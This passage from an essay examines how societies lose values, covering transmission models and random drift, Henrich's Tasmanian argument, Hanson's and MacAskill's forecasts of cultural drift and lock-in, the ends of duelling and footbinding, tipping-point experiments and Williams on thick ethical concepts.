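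The evidence on education is more mixed. *Cultural Transmission and Socialization Spillovers in Education* used data on American school pupils and their friends. Less educated parents behaved as Bisin and Verdier predict, making less effort when their children mixed more with others from similar families. Highly educated parents made more effort in that situation. Every parent can see the use of education, though, so these parents may have been responding to ambitious neighbours rather than trying to preserve a way of life.

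None of these studies follows a single moral value such as thrift or honesty. Religious parents can join and pay for churches and schools that help pass on their faith. Parents who want to raise an honest child in a dishonest town have few such institutions, and quite possibly each dishonest neighbour undoes some of their work.

### Loss by chance

If A parents and B parents make equal efforts, the formula gives no change, but this is true only on average. In a small group, more children than expected may happen to copy holders of one value, and the next generation then starts from the new proportions. Biologists call the equivalent process in genes random drift.

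In the simplest case, there is no teaching, and each member of a new generation of *N* people copies the value of a random person in the previous generation. This repeats until everyone has the same value. If a share *p* of people start with value A, A is eventually lost with probability 1 − *p*. This is because, after enough generations, everyone's value traces back to one person in the starting generation. Each person in that generation was equally likely to be the source, so the chance that the source held A is *p*.

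Loss may take a very long time. The average number of generations until one value has replaced the other is roughly

−2*N*[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For 100 people divided equally, this comes to about 139 generations, or some 3,500 years at 25 years each. It would be about 555 generations for the 400 Urapmin, and about 1.4 million generations for a country of a million people. That is 35 million years, more than a hundred times as long as our species has existed. Chance moves the share by about 5 percentage points per generation in the group of 100, but by only 0.05 points in the country, because lucky and unlucky cases nearly cancel out in a population that large.

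A rare value is much more likely to die out by chance in a small group than in a large one. If one person in a group of 100 holds it, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in the next generation copies that person. In the version of Bisin and Verdier's model where A settles at 25 per cent, the extra effort of a lone A parent lowers that chance only to about 30 per cent. In a population of a million, one per cent is 10,000 people, and there is practically no chance that nobody copies any of them.

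Drift poorly explains why a modern nation would lose a value, because people do not copy at random and even a slight preference outweighs chance in a large population. It better explains the loss of something that only a few elders in an isolated community still know.

### The Tasmanian case

The best-known argument that small populations lose parts of their culture concerns skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites, but both disappear from the archaeological record during the last four thousand years. Europeans who arrived in the eighteenth century recorded far fewer kinds of tools than mainland people had.

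The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), rests on the idea that technical knowledge belongs to populations more than to clever individuals. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter he co-wrote, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which twenty of its readers and twenty capuchin monkeys are dropped into a central African forest without equipment. After six months, more monkeys than readers would probably still be alive.

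In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, by an average amount α. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or a useful mistake. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

When *N* is too small, this is negative and the skill deteriorates. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners to maintain the skill. A harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,500. Henrich argued that isolation had left the Tasmanians with too few people to sustain their most difficult techniques, while simple ones survived.

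Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. On this view, they may have given up fishing because hunting seals and gathering shellfish were better uses of their time. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), by Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues, also disputes the model's assumptions. Children in small societies learn many skills from their parents rather than from the island's best toolmaker, and comparisons of hunter-gatherer groups do not show that larger ones generally have more complex tools. Henrich and several colleagues defended the model the same year. They could cite Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's finding that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. The idea that larger populations sustain more complex tools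 therefore has some support, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it because the same remains are consistent with a sensible change of diet.

The model applies awkwardly to values, because a child can grasp that stealing is wrong without learning from the most honest person on the island, whereas a fishhook must be copied well to catch fish. The model fits better when living by a value takes long practice. For example, a community might lose the skill of settling feuds impartially when its last good mediators die, but still admire impartiality for some time.

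### Hanson's forecast of cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses "drift" more loosely than biologists do. He thinks large modern societies are in danger because so few of their cultures die. His February 2025 essay *Our Big Oops* starts from a view much like Morris's, that natural selection keeps cultures useful to their members. Selection can keep up with changes in the environment and in the cultures themselves only if there are many different cultures and the bad ones fail often enough.

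Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon destroyed any that went wrong. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single elite culture has come to dominate the nations. Peace and wealth now let failing cultures survive. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change basic norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Technology and business still improve because a firm can try something new on its own, but anyone who departs alone from norms about marriage or status suffers for it.

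Hanson expects values to change at random under these conditions, but also to move predictably back towards the habits of foragers. He sees this shift in the growth of leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and in the decline of religion, self-control and fertility. In *Staying Like Foragers* he partly blames schools, which bring young elites together and let them form youth cultures. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, children copy one another more and their parents less.

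Hanson forecasts that the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, until innovation stops. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double in number about every twenty years, to take over within a few centuries, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. At that rate, the Amish would grow from roughly 400,000 people to today's world population in a little under three centuries. Hanson expects the new majority to grow rich and begin drifting too. In a later blog post, he warns that civilisations may go on falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive adaptation.

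A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts that the Amish would stay the same for so long and suggests that they might rediscover liberal values as they grew. Bisin and Verdier's model gives this objection some support. If parents work harder to pass on their values when they are in the minority, a group with more children settles at a larger share of the population but does not absorb everyone else, because its parents make less effort as their values become common. Hanson would have to show that the Amish will keep their distance from outsiders even when they are no longer a small group.

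Falling birth rates, Hanson's main evidence, may have a simpler cause. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes them to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third, and says the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. If costs are the explanation, people may value parenthood as much as their grandparents did and still have fewer children. Hanson could reply that a well-adapted culture would have found a way to meet the costs, but failing to do so would hardly show that a culture's values had drifted.

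Hanson calls a value maladaptive if the groups that hold it dwindle, whether or not the value is good. He says that even people who don't care about survival should mind maladaptive values, because a lineage that disappears can't achieve anything else. This overlooks how often values pass to other people's children. Monks and nuns have kept celibacy going for well over a thousand years by recruiting. A low birth rate endangers a value only if its holders also fail to recruit outsiders.

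### MacAskill's forecast of lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about the opposite outcome, in which values stop changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compares society to molten glass, which can be shaped until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims contentious: that society is plastic now, that anyone can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

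MacAskill gives a fuller argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI. He uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values beforehand, but afterwards hold only a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. Values can still change within that set, and the definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence.

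He concedes that values have always changed, but thinks this is largely because rulers die and cannot determine what their successors will want. Persecution has sometimes wiped out a set of beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. But the Church could not stop its own later members from changing their minds.

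MacAskill expects technology to remove this limit. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, a government could appoint a system to enforce its constitution, store copies of that system, and consult the original whenever later versions might have changed from it. Rulers might live indefinitely. People might choose their children's preferences, or fix their own so that no evidence could change them. A single world power would have no rivals to threaten it. A regime wouldn't need all of this at once. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

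If every parent in Bisin and Verdier's model could choose their children's values with certainty, *d*_A and *d*_B would both equal 1. Each value's share of the population would then never change, as long as all groups had equally many children, so a value held by 3 per cent of people would stay at 3 per cent. If only A parents had the technology to do this, A would take over. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who gets the technology first, which is one reason MacAskill worries about concentrated power.

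Hanson had answered the earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the 2022 book. He points out that immortality doesn't make values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and their values still change a great deal. Software can also last for ever, but it decays as programmers alter it. The stored copies in MacAskill's later essay partly address this, since people could use them to detect that a newer system had changed. But someone would still have to apply old principles to situations that their authors never imagined, and people who agree on a principle often disagree about how to apply it.

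MacAskill had proposed a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, with international rules to keep any one country or set of values from winning too soon. Hanson also objects to this proposal, because he thinks a body strong enough to enforce such rules might itself freeze values in place. MacAskill had acknowledged what he called the lock-in paradox, that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which includes the 2025 essay, proposes some explicitly temporary commitments. In January 2026 Forethought published further essays by MacAskill on an international project to build AGI and on world government, the kind of central power that Hanson fears.

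Hanson and MacAskill agree that a world with one dominant culture has lost an important source of change, because no rival can displace that culture. They disagree about whether its values would then stop changing. Hanson extrapolates from birth rates and social trends that could reverse within a generation. MacAskill's argument depends on rulers gaining powers that none has yet had, and he is not certain they will. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be. If he is right about lock-in, a value outside the permitted set might survive in books that people could still read and understand, but nobody with power would adopt it again.

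## How arguments and shifting expectations overturn a value

People can turn against a value, or the conduct it demands, within their own lifetimes. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea. By the time Wellington died in 1852, a British gentleman who issued a challenge was more likely to look ridiculous than brave. Men still insulted one another, so a lack of occasions for duelling does not explain the change, and twenty-three years is too short for one generation to replace another. De Wildt and van de Poel's simulated revolutions leave out changes of this kind.

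### Problems the old outlook cannot handle

Baker (2019), in *The structure of moral revolutions*, adapts Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions. According to Kuhn, scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until they find so many results it cannot explain that some of them adopt another. In Baker's version, dissenters draw attention to moral problems that the accepted outlook cannot handle and propose a new one that can.

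One of his cases is the dissection of corpses. In early nineteenth-century Britain, dissection was part of the punishment for murder, and anatomists could legally obtain few other bodies. Medical schools needed far more and bought them from grave robbers. In 1828 it emerged that William Burke and William Hare had murdered sixteen people in Edinburgh to sell their bodies. People wanted surgeons who knew anatomy but thought dissection was a disgrace. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers argued that the dead should be useful to the living, and Bentham left his own body for dissection. In 1832 Parliament let the schools use unclaimed bodies, which in practice meant the bodies of the poor. People later came to see leaving one's body to a medical school as generous. Dissection stopped being a disgrace, but people still respected the dead, and many medical schools now hold ceremonies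 to thank their donors.

Moral revolutions can also make people stricter. Baker describes how American doctors in the nineteenth century campaigned to criminalize abortion, which the common law had tolerated until a woman first felt the fetus move. He also devotes a chapter to counter-revolutions, in which supporters of a defeated moral outlook try to restore it.

The comparison with science is weakest over what counts as a problem. Astronomers with rival theories could still agree roughly where Mars was, but a moral difficulty may trouble only people who already doubt the old outlook. Everyone in Wellington's circle knew that duels killed men over trifles, and for a long time most of them accepted these deaths as necessary to defend honour.

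### Whether honour survived the duel

Arguments against duelling were old by 1829. The Church had long considered it immoral, Enlightenment philosophers had considered it irrational, and states across Europe had made it illegal, according to The Independent's review of *The Honor Code* (2010) by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah finds a similar delay between the arguments against a practice and its end in the histories of Chinese footbinding and Atlantic slavery. He argues that such practices end when people come to see them as dishonourable.

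Appiah defines honour as an entitlement to respect. A duel showed that both men belonged to the class whose members owed each other satisfaction for an insult. In his account, gentlemen could no longer win respect by duelling once newspapers reported duels to a public that found them absurd, and once tradesmen began to fight them too.

The long delay shows that moral arguments were not enough to end duelling, but they may still have been necessary. The newspaper readers who laughed at duellists presumably already thought it foolish to kill a man over an insult. Baker's dissenters may supply the reasons for finding a practice shameful, and Appiah's account would then explain when people start to act on those reasons.

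In 1843 a British lieutenant killed his brother-in-law, a colonel, in a duel. The following year the government amended the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, to declare that it suited the character of honourable men to apologise for a wrong and to accept an apology frankly. Officers who fought could lose their commissions. Honour had once required men to duel, and the government now appealed to it as a reason not to. A New Humanist review of Appiah describes his revolutions as coming from below rather than from legislation. The 1844 rules came from above, although they probably worked partly because opinion had already shifted.

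This looks like what Rescher called restandardisation, because the value stayed while its standard changed. Appiah does not want people to give up honour either. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he said he hoped to "democratise" it.

Whether honour disappeared still depends on how one defines it. Honour survived if it means an entitlement to respect, and it is hard to imagine a society without that. But if it means a gentleman's readiness to risk his life over an insult, it has lost both its adherents and its standing in Britain. The broad definition fits the evidence from 1844 better, since the government expected officers to recognise an apology as honourable. However, that definition makes honour almost impossible to lose and obscures how much a duellist of 1800 would have thought was missing. Whether people today can still understand his idea of honour is a separate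 question.

### Revolutions without converts

Baker and Appiah both describe people who come to see a practice differently. Pleasants (2018), in an article that shares the title of Baker's book, *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, objects that moral revolutions don't have to change individual minds. For example, nobody had to argue an Englishman born in 1850 out of duelling. He grew up among men who didn't fight duels, and he might never have thought about whether they were right.

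People do sometimes change their minds in large numbers. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach studied American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010, and estimated that about two-thirds of the increase came from people changing their views and one-third from younger generations replacing older ones. So Pleasants's point is best read as a warning against assuming that a revolution needs mass conversion. A society can also abandon a practice if people keep their opinions but stop expecting others to enforce it.

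### Norms that few people privately support

In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described what became known as pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but each believes that most of the others accept it. They all conform to avoid disapproval, and this gives one another more evidence that the norm is popular.

In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 per cent said yes. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure and offered all of them a job-matching service for their wives. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent signed up, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.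 The information changed what some men did without giving them any new argument about women's work.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a practice that people follow because they believe others in their group follow it and think they should too. She applies this definition to female genital cutting. A mother may dislike the practice and still have her daughter cut because she expects that neighbours would shun an uncut girl, or that no family would accept the girl as a bride.

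Surveys offer some evidence that parents have their daughters cut against their own wishes. In 2013 UNICEF reported that 76 per cent of women and girls aged 15 to 49 in Burkina Faso had undergone genital cutting, but only 9 per cent thought the practice should continue. This gap exaggerates how many parents currently act against their wishes. Most of the women had been cut years earlier, when support may have been higher, and some may have hidden their support from interviewers because the country had banned cutting in 1996.

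Bicchieri concludes that telling parents about the health risks of cutting girls isn't enough if they still expect others to condemn them for leaving a daughter uncut. They also need to see others change. One of her examples is a Sudanese campaign that began in 2008. Colloquial Arabic had an insulting word for an uncut girl but no common word of praise, so the campaign promoted *saleema*, meaning whole or unharmed. Parents could then leave a daughter uncut and still value her purity, much as a British officer could apologise instead of duelling and still value his honour.

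Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues cast doubt on part of this explanation in 2015. If families cut their daughters mainly to match their neighbours, nearly all the families in a community should do it, or nearly none. The researchers studied 45 communities in Sudan and found many in between, with cutting and non-cutting families living side by side. Social expectations may still matter there, but many families evidently differ from their neighbours, so a campaign can't count on the rest following once some stop.

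### How footbinding ended

Footbinding lasted in China for nearly a thousand years and then mostly ended within a generation or two. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained this in 1996 as the end of a convention. Families bound their daughters' feet because respectable families wanted brides with bound feet. A family that stopped alone would hurt its daughter's chances of marriage, even if every other family also wanted to stop.

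This differs from pluralistic ignorance, because learning what other people thought would not have been enough to end the practice. Reformers therefore founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. Each family that joined made it safer for others to join. According to figures Mackie cites, footbinding in Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to practically nothing by 1919. In 1997 the women of a Senegalese village announced that they would stop genital cutting, and a local religious leader pointed out that the villages they intermarried with would have to stop too. Groups of villages then made joint declarations, as Mackie's account would suggest.

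Appiah attributes the end of footbinding to concern for national honour. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, moral appeals had failed, and the practice disappeared only when China's honour seemed to be at stake. In 1898, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made foreigners ridicule China as much as footbinding. Concern for honour may explain why educated men started the associations, and Mackie's account explains why the pledges worked.

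Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offered an economic explanation in 2017, after interviewing some 1,800 elderly women in rural China. They argue that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that families stopped when factory-made cloth made this work less profitable. If they are right, many rural families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet before any reformer reached them, and the pledges explain less of the decline.

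### When a fallen norm means a lost value

If a norm falls because people discover that most others reject it too, the value behind it may already have lost most of its adherents and now loses its public standing. In Saudi Arabia, for example, men's private support for keeping women at home was low before anyone told them how low it was.

By contrast, the parents who joined the anti-footbinding associations still wanted their daughters to make respectable marriages, and many surely still valued chastity and modesty in a bride. But they had stopped treating small feet as a sign of these qualities. The end of footbinding therefore did not mean that the Chinese no longer valued chastity.

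When people abandon a norm, their new conduct and how they justify it help show whether the value behind the norm has disappeared. If they defend the new conduct by appealing to the old value, as the Articles of War did, the value has kept its standing. The evidence of loss is much stronger if several norms with little in common except that value all fall, and nobody proposes new conduct in its name. The Dutch case comes close, because norms about virginity at marriage, unmarried couples and contraception all weakened, and most Dutch people did not then look for a more modern way to practise chastity.

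The speed of a norm's collapse is weak evidence of how many people held the value beforehand. A small change in who is willing to break a norm first can determine whether it survives.

### Ten people and one threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of a hundred potential rioters. The example works just as well with ten people who all publicly uphold a rule, such as that no respectable family lets its son marry a woman with unbound feet. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must openly drop the rule before that person will too.

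| Thresholds | People who drop the rule | People who still uphold it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, the person with a threshold of 0 drops the rule whatever others do. The person with a threshold of 1 then drops it too, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until nobody upholds the rule. In the middle row, the person whose threshold was 1 now has a threshold of 2. Only the first person drops the rule, because everyone else needs at least two others to do so first, and public support stays at 90 per cent. In the bottom row, the change affects someone with a higher threshold, and the collapse stops halfway.

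A visitor would probably conclude that the first village had rejected the rule and the second was devoted to it, even though nine of the ten people are the same in both. Thresholds also don't measure what people privately think. All ten might dislike the rule and differ only in how much they fear opposing it alone.

The model shows why pledges can work even when nobody's threshold changes. If the two people with a threshold of 2 in the middle row agree to drop the rule together, each can count the other and the person who has already dropped it, which meets their threshold. Three people have then dropped the rule, so the person with a threshold of 3 follows, and soon everyone else does.

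*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, tested a model of this type in the laboratory. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who abandoned it early was penalised for being different. The paper reports that the model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept it, even when participants could decide how large the penalty for nonconformity would be, so people can evidently stay stuck with a norm that benefits none of them even when they have no tradition to defend.

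### Committed minorities

If a few people refuse to follow a convention, whatever the consequences for them, they may be able to overturn it for everyone. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people this takes. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

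The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 per cent or more, most of the other participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded.

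Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name most likely to match. In large populations, the model's tipping point is 24.3 per cent. It rises with the length of people's memories but stays well below half. The researchers stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the participants had no reason except money to prefer one name to another. Someone who thinks sex before marriage is wrong won't change their mind just because a quarter of their acquaintances disagree. The researchers acknowledge that emotional commitment to established behaviour can create further resistance. When they gave the actors in their model a bias towards the existing convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But they did not include committed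 defenders of the old name, and traditional values usually have such defenders. The result therefore applies more directly to a value's standing, which depends on people matching one another's behaviour, than to private adherence.

### Why harm and fairness arguments gain ground

Threshold models do not predict which side will win, since a committed minority could just as well restore an old norm as overturn it. *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) proposes that when one group responds to a broader set of moral arguments than another, the whole population moves in one direction, towards the views of the group with the narrower set.

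One account of how arguments overturn a value starts from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing", because they concern what happens to individuals. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity are "binding", because they concern the group and its order. In surveys, moral conservatives call both individualizing and binding arguments relevant, while moral liberals mostly respond to individualizing ones. If individualizing arguments support one side of an issue better than the other, that side has an argument advantage. For example, supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority.

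A small example shows how this moves opinion. A society has 4,000 liberals and 4,000 conservatives, and half of each group favours same-sex marriage. In each round, a tenth of each group hears an argument from someone chosen at random from the whole society. Conservatives always change their minds if the speaker disagrees with them. Liberals always accept an argument for same-sex marriage but accept only half of the arguments against it. In the first round, 100 liberals switch in favour and 50 switch against, so liberal support rises from 2,000 to 2,050. Among conservatives, 100 switch each way, so support stays at 2,000. In the next round, conservatives hear supporters slightly more often than opponents because more liberals are now supporters, and conservative support begins to rise too.

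Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the general form. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, *m* its share of the whole population, *q* the proportion of liberals, and *a* the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1. If *k* is the chance that someone hears an argument and is open to it, then in each step

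Δ*l* = *k*[*m*(1 − *l*) − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

Δ*c* = *kq*(*l* − *c*).

Conservatives therefore move towards the advantaged opinion whenever it is more popular among liberals. The change is faster if the advantage is larger or there are more liberals. For the theory to hold, arguments must occasionally persuade some people, but most people need not reason carefully about morality.

The crucial assumption is that individualizing arguments can sway everyone, while binding ones mainly sway conservatives. Earlier experiments on this gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested it on 375 people and nine issues in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, and found support for it.

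### Forecasts of American opinion

The researchers measure an issue's argument advantage by showing people a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and asking which ones could support each side. People who disagree about an issue give much the same answers.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes an early application of the model to 74 issues in the United States. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the fairness arguments are nearly all on one side. Opinion on euthanasia and pornography moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments. The model also implies that liberals and conservatives should move in the same direction, with liberals ahead. In *Was There a Culture War?*, Baldassarri and Park independently found this pattern in American surveys. Democrats adopted progressive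 views on moral issues early, and Republicans followed later.

A theory can easily fit trends that have already happened, so in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) also made forecasts. They first tested how well they could have predicted 63 American opinions in 2018 from survey data up to 2010. Their typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 5.3 for extending past trends and about 6.7 for assuming no change. However, people rated the arguments after 2010, so the changes in opinion may have influenced the ratings.

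They also published forecasts before seeing the next survey, in 2020 and 2021. This was a harder test, and the forecasts did less well. The typical error was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change, and the direction was right for 68 per cent of 60 opinions. The pandemic had forced the survey to move online, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had also affected opinion on policing, race and the speech of people who advocate military rule. Without 14 items related to these events, the success rate rises to 76 per cent. Excluding them is reasonable, but the researchers did so after seeing the results.

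### Beyond the United States, and a recent reversal

Strimling and colleagues then tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys that go back to the 1980s. They had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments, and the two countries' ratings were almost identical. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and the worldwide change in opinion was 0.63 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), a strong result for a theory that does not include wealth, religion or politics. Opinion also moved faster in societies whose members relied more on individualizing arguments.

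The theory failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Support for equal rights fell, even though individualizing arguments strongly favour them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to rising immigration, which the theory leaves out because it treats the arguments as fixed. Their data also show another failure, which they do not discuss. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly across the 35 countries with data, although individualizing arguments count against it.

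Recent American opinion is a more serious difficulty for the model. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, but had fallen to 62 per cent by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell by 21 points, to 35 per cent, while among Democrats it stayed at about 81 per cent. The issue has one of the largest argument advantages. In the model, conservatives move towards the liberal position whenever it is more popular among liberals, so their support should have kept rising.

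If conservatives now talk mostly to one another, their opinions would stop moving in the model but would not move back, because equal numbers would switch in each direction. Party membership is also only a rough guide to moral outlook, and some supporters of gay rights may have left the Republican Party, but that can't explain a fall in the country as a whole. Strimling and colleagues could say that political events have temporarily outweighed the arguments, which would be convincing if the rise resumes within a few years. If the decline continues for a decade or more, the theory will need to explain how people come to find different arguments persuasive.

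### Whether loyalty, authority and purity disappear

In the model, if the arguments never change and there are some liberals, an opinion with any argument advantage eventually spreads to everyone. Opinions that rest on binding arguments therefore disappear on every issue where individualizing arguments favour the other side, even if most conservatives never stop caring about loyalty, authority and purity.

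The values themselves cannot disappear in this model because the proportion of conservatives is fixed, and conservatives find purity as relevant after losing an issue as before. Strimling and colleagues therefore assume that these values survive, so the success of their forecasts is not evidence for it. Purity would disappear only if nearly everyone became a moral liberal. Inglehart's theory that prosperity shifts people's priorities might explain a move in that direction, but the argument model does not.

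A value that was overridden on every contested issue could still lose much of its standing. A man might privately feel that a wedding violates purity but know that his neighbours would not accept this as a reason to forbid it.

The two kinds of argument don't conflict on every issue, though. A betrayed spouse, for example, can complain of both disloyalty and harm. Participants rated the individualizing arguments for and against adultery as almost even, and acceptance of adultery fell worldwide. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows that only 7 per cent of adults found affairs morally acceptable in 2001 and 8 per cent in 2025, while acceptance of divorce and premarital sex rose considerably.

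Some evidence also suggests that binding concerns can still make norms stricter. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed people in 90 societies about ordinary behaviour and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A growing concern about harm could explain the stricter norms on inconsiderate behaviour, but the change on vulgarity is harder to explain that way because the researchers class vulgarity as a binding concern.

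## When the concept behind a value stops making sense

People who overturn a value usually understand what they are rejecting. Newspaper readers who laughed at duellists in the 1840s knew why a gentleman might risk his life rather than apologise. Someone reading about one of those duels today can find out who challenged whom, and over what, and still not understand why anyone would think apologising was worse than risking death. If nobody can understand this any more, people have lost the duellists' concept of honour as well as the value.

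### Concepts that describe and judge at once

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of this kind of loss in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His account concerns "thick" ethical concepts, which guide action but apply only when certain facts hold. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, gives the example of infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity condemns them, but the accusation is false if they broke no agreement. Concepts such as right and wrong are "thin". Saying "she did wrong" condemns her without specifying whether she lied, stole or ran away from a battle.

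Some philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, thought that a thick concept has two separable parts. Cowardice, for example, would combine a description of someone's attitude to danger with disapproval of it. If so, little of the concept can be lost, because people who stop disapproving can keep using the description. Williams denied that the parts can be separated. Following John McDowell, he argued that someone with no feeling for the point of a thick concept could not tell how its users would apply it to new cases. Chastity, for example, can't be reduced to avoiding sex outside marriage, since St Jerome thought a man could sin by loving his own wife too ardently. His judgement makes sense only given certain Christian ideas about desire.

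An outsider can learn those ideas, as Williams accepted. An anthropologist may learn to apply a people's concepts as reliably as they do without sharing their outlook.

Samuel Scheffler objected that the contrast between thick and thin is only one of degree. As Scanlon reports the objection, ethical theories also use concepts such as consent, well-being and privacy, which have plenty of factual content. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the argument here. It suggests that values also differ by degree in how much they depend on a particular way of life. Truthfulness depends on much less than a duellist's honour, which needed gentlemen, seconds and a public that knew what a challenge was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams argued that every human society needs to accept truth and truthfulness as values.

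### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Williams's argument has three premises:

1. People in an unreflective society can have ethical knowledge, which they express in their thick concepts.
2. Reflection tends to make people give up some of those concepts.
3. Reflection does not supply new ethical knowledge to replace what they lose.

He drew the "notably un-Socratic conclusion" that reflection can destroy knowledge. Socrates had thought that people gain knowledge by examining their beliefs.

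Suppose a villager in 1700 judges that her neighbour has behaved unchastely. She has good evidence, she uses the word as everyone around her does, and she would take the judgement back if the facts turned out to be different. Williams would say she knows that her neighbour was unchaste. Her descendants learn more about history and human nature, and stop believing some of the things that gave chastity its point. They no longer want to think in those terms. They can see that she judged correctly, but they can't make such a judgement themselves. Chastity was one of Williams's examples, and he thought modern societies had given the concept up, lost their hold on it or drifted away from it over two centuries or less.

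The descendants still have thin concepts, but Williams denied in 1985 that people could use these to state ethical knowledge, as *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* notes. He didn't think the descendants were necessarily worse off. He thought that people can gain understanding while losing knowledge, and that a society with ethical knowledge is not always in the best ethical state.

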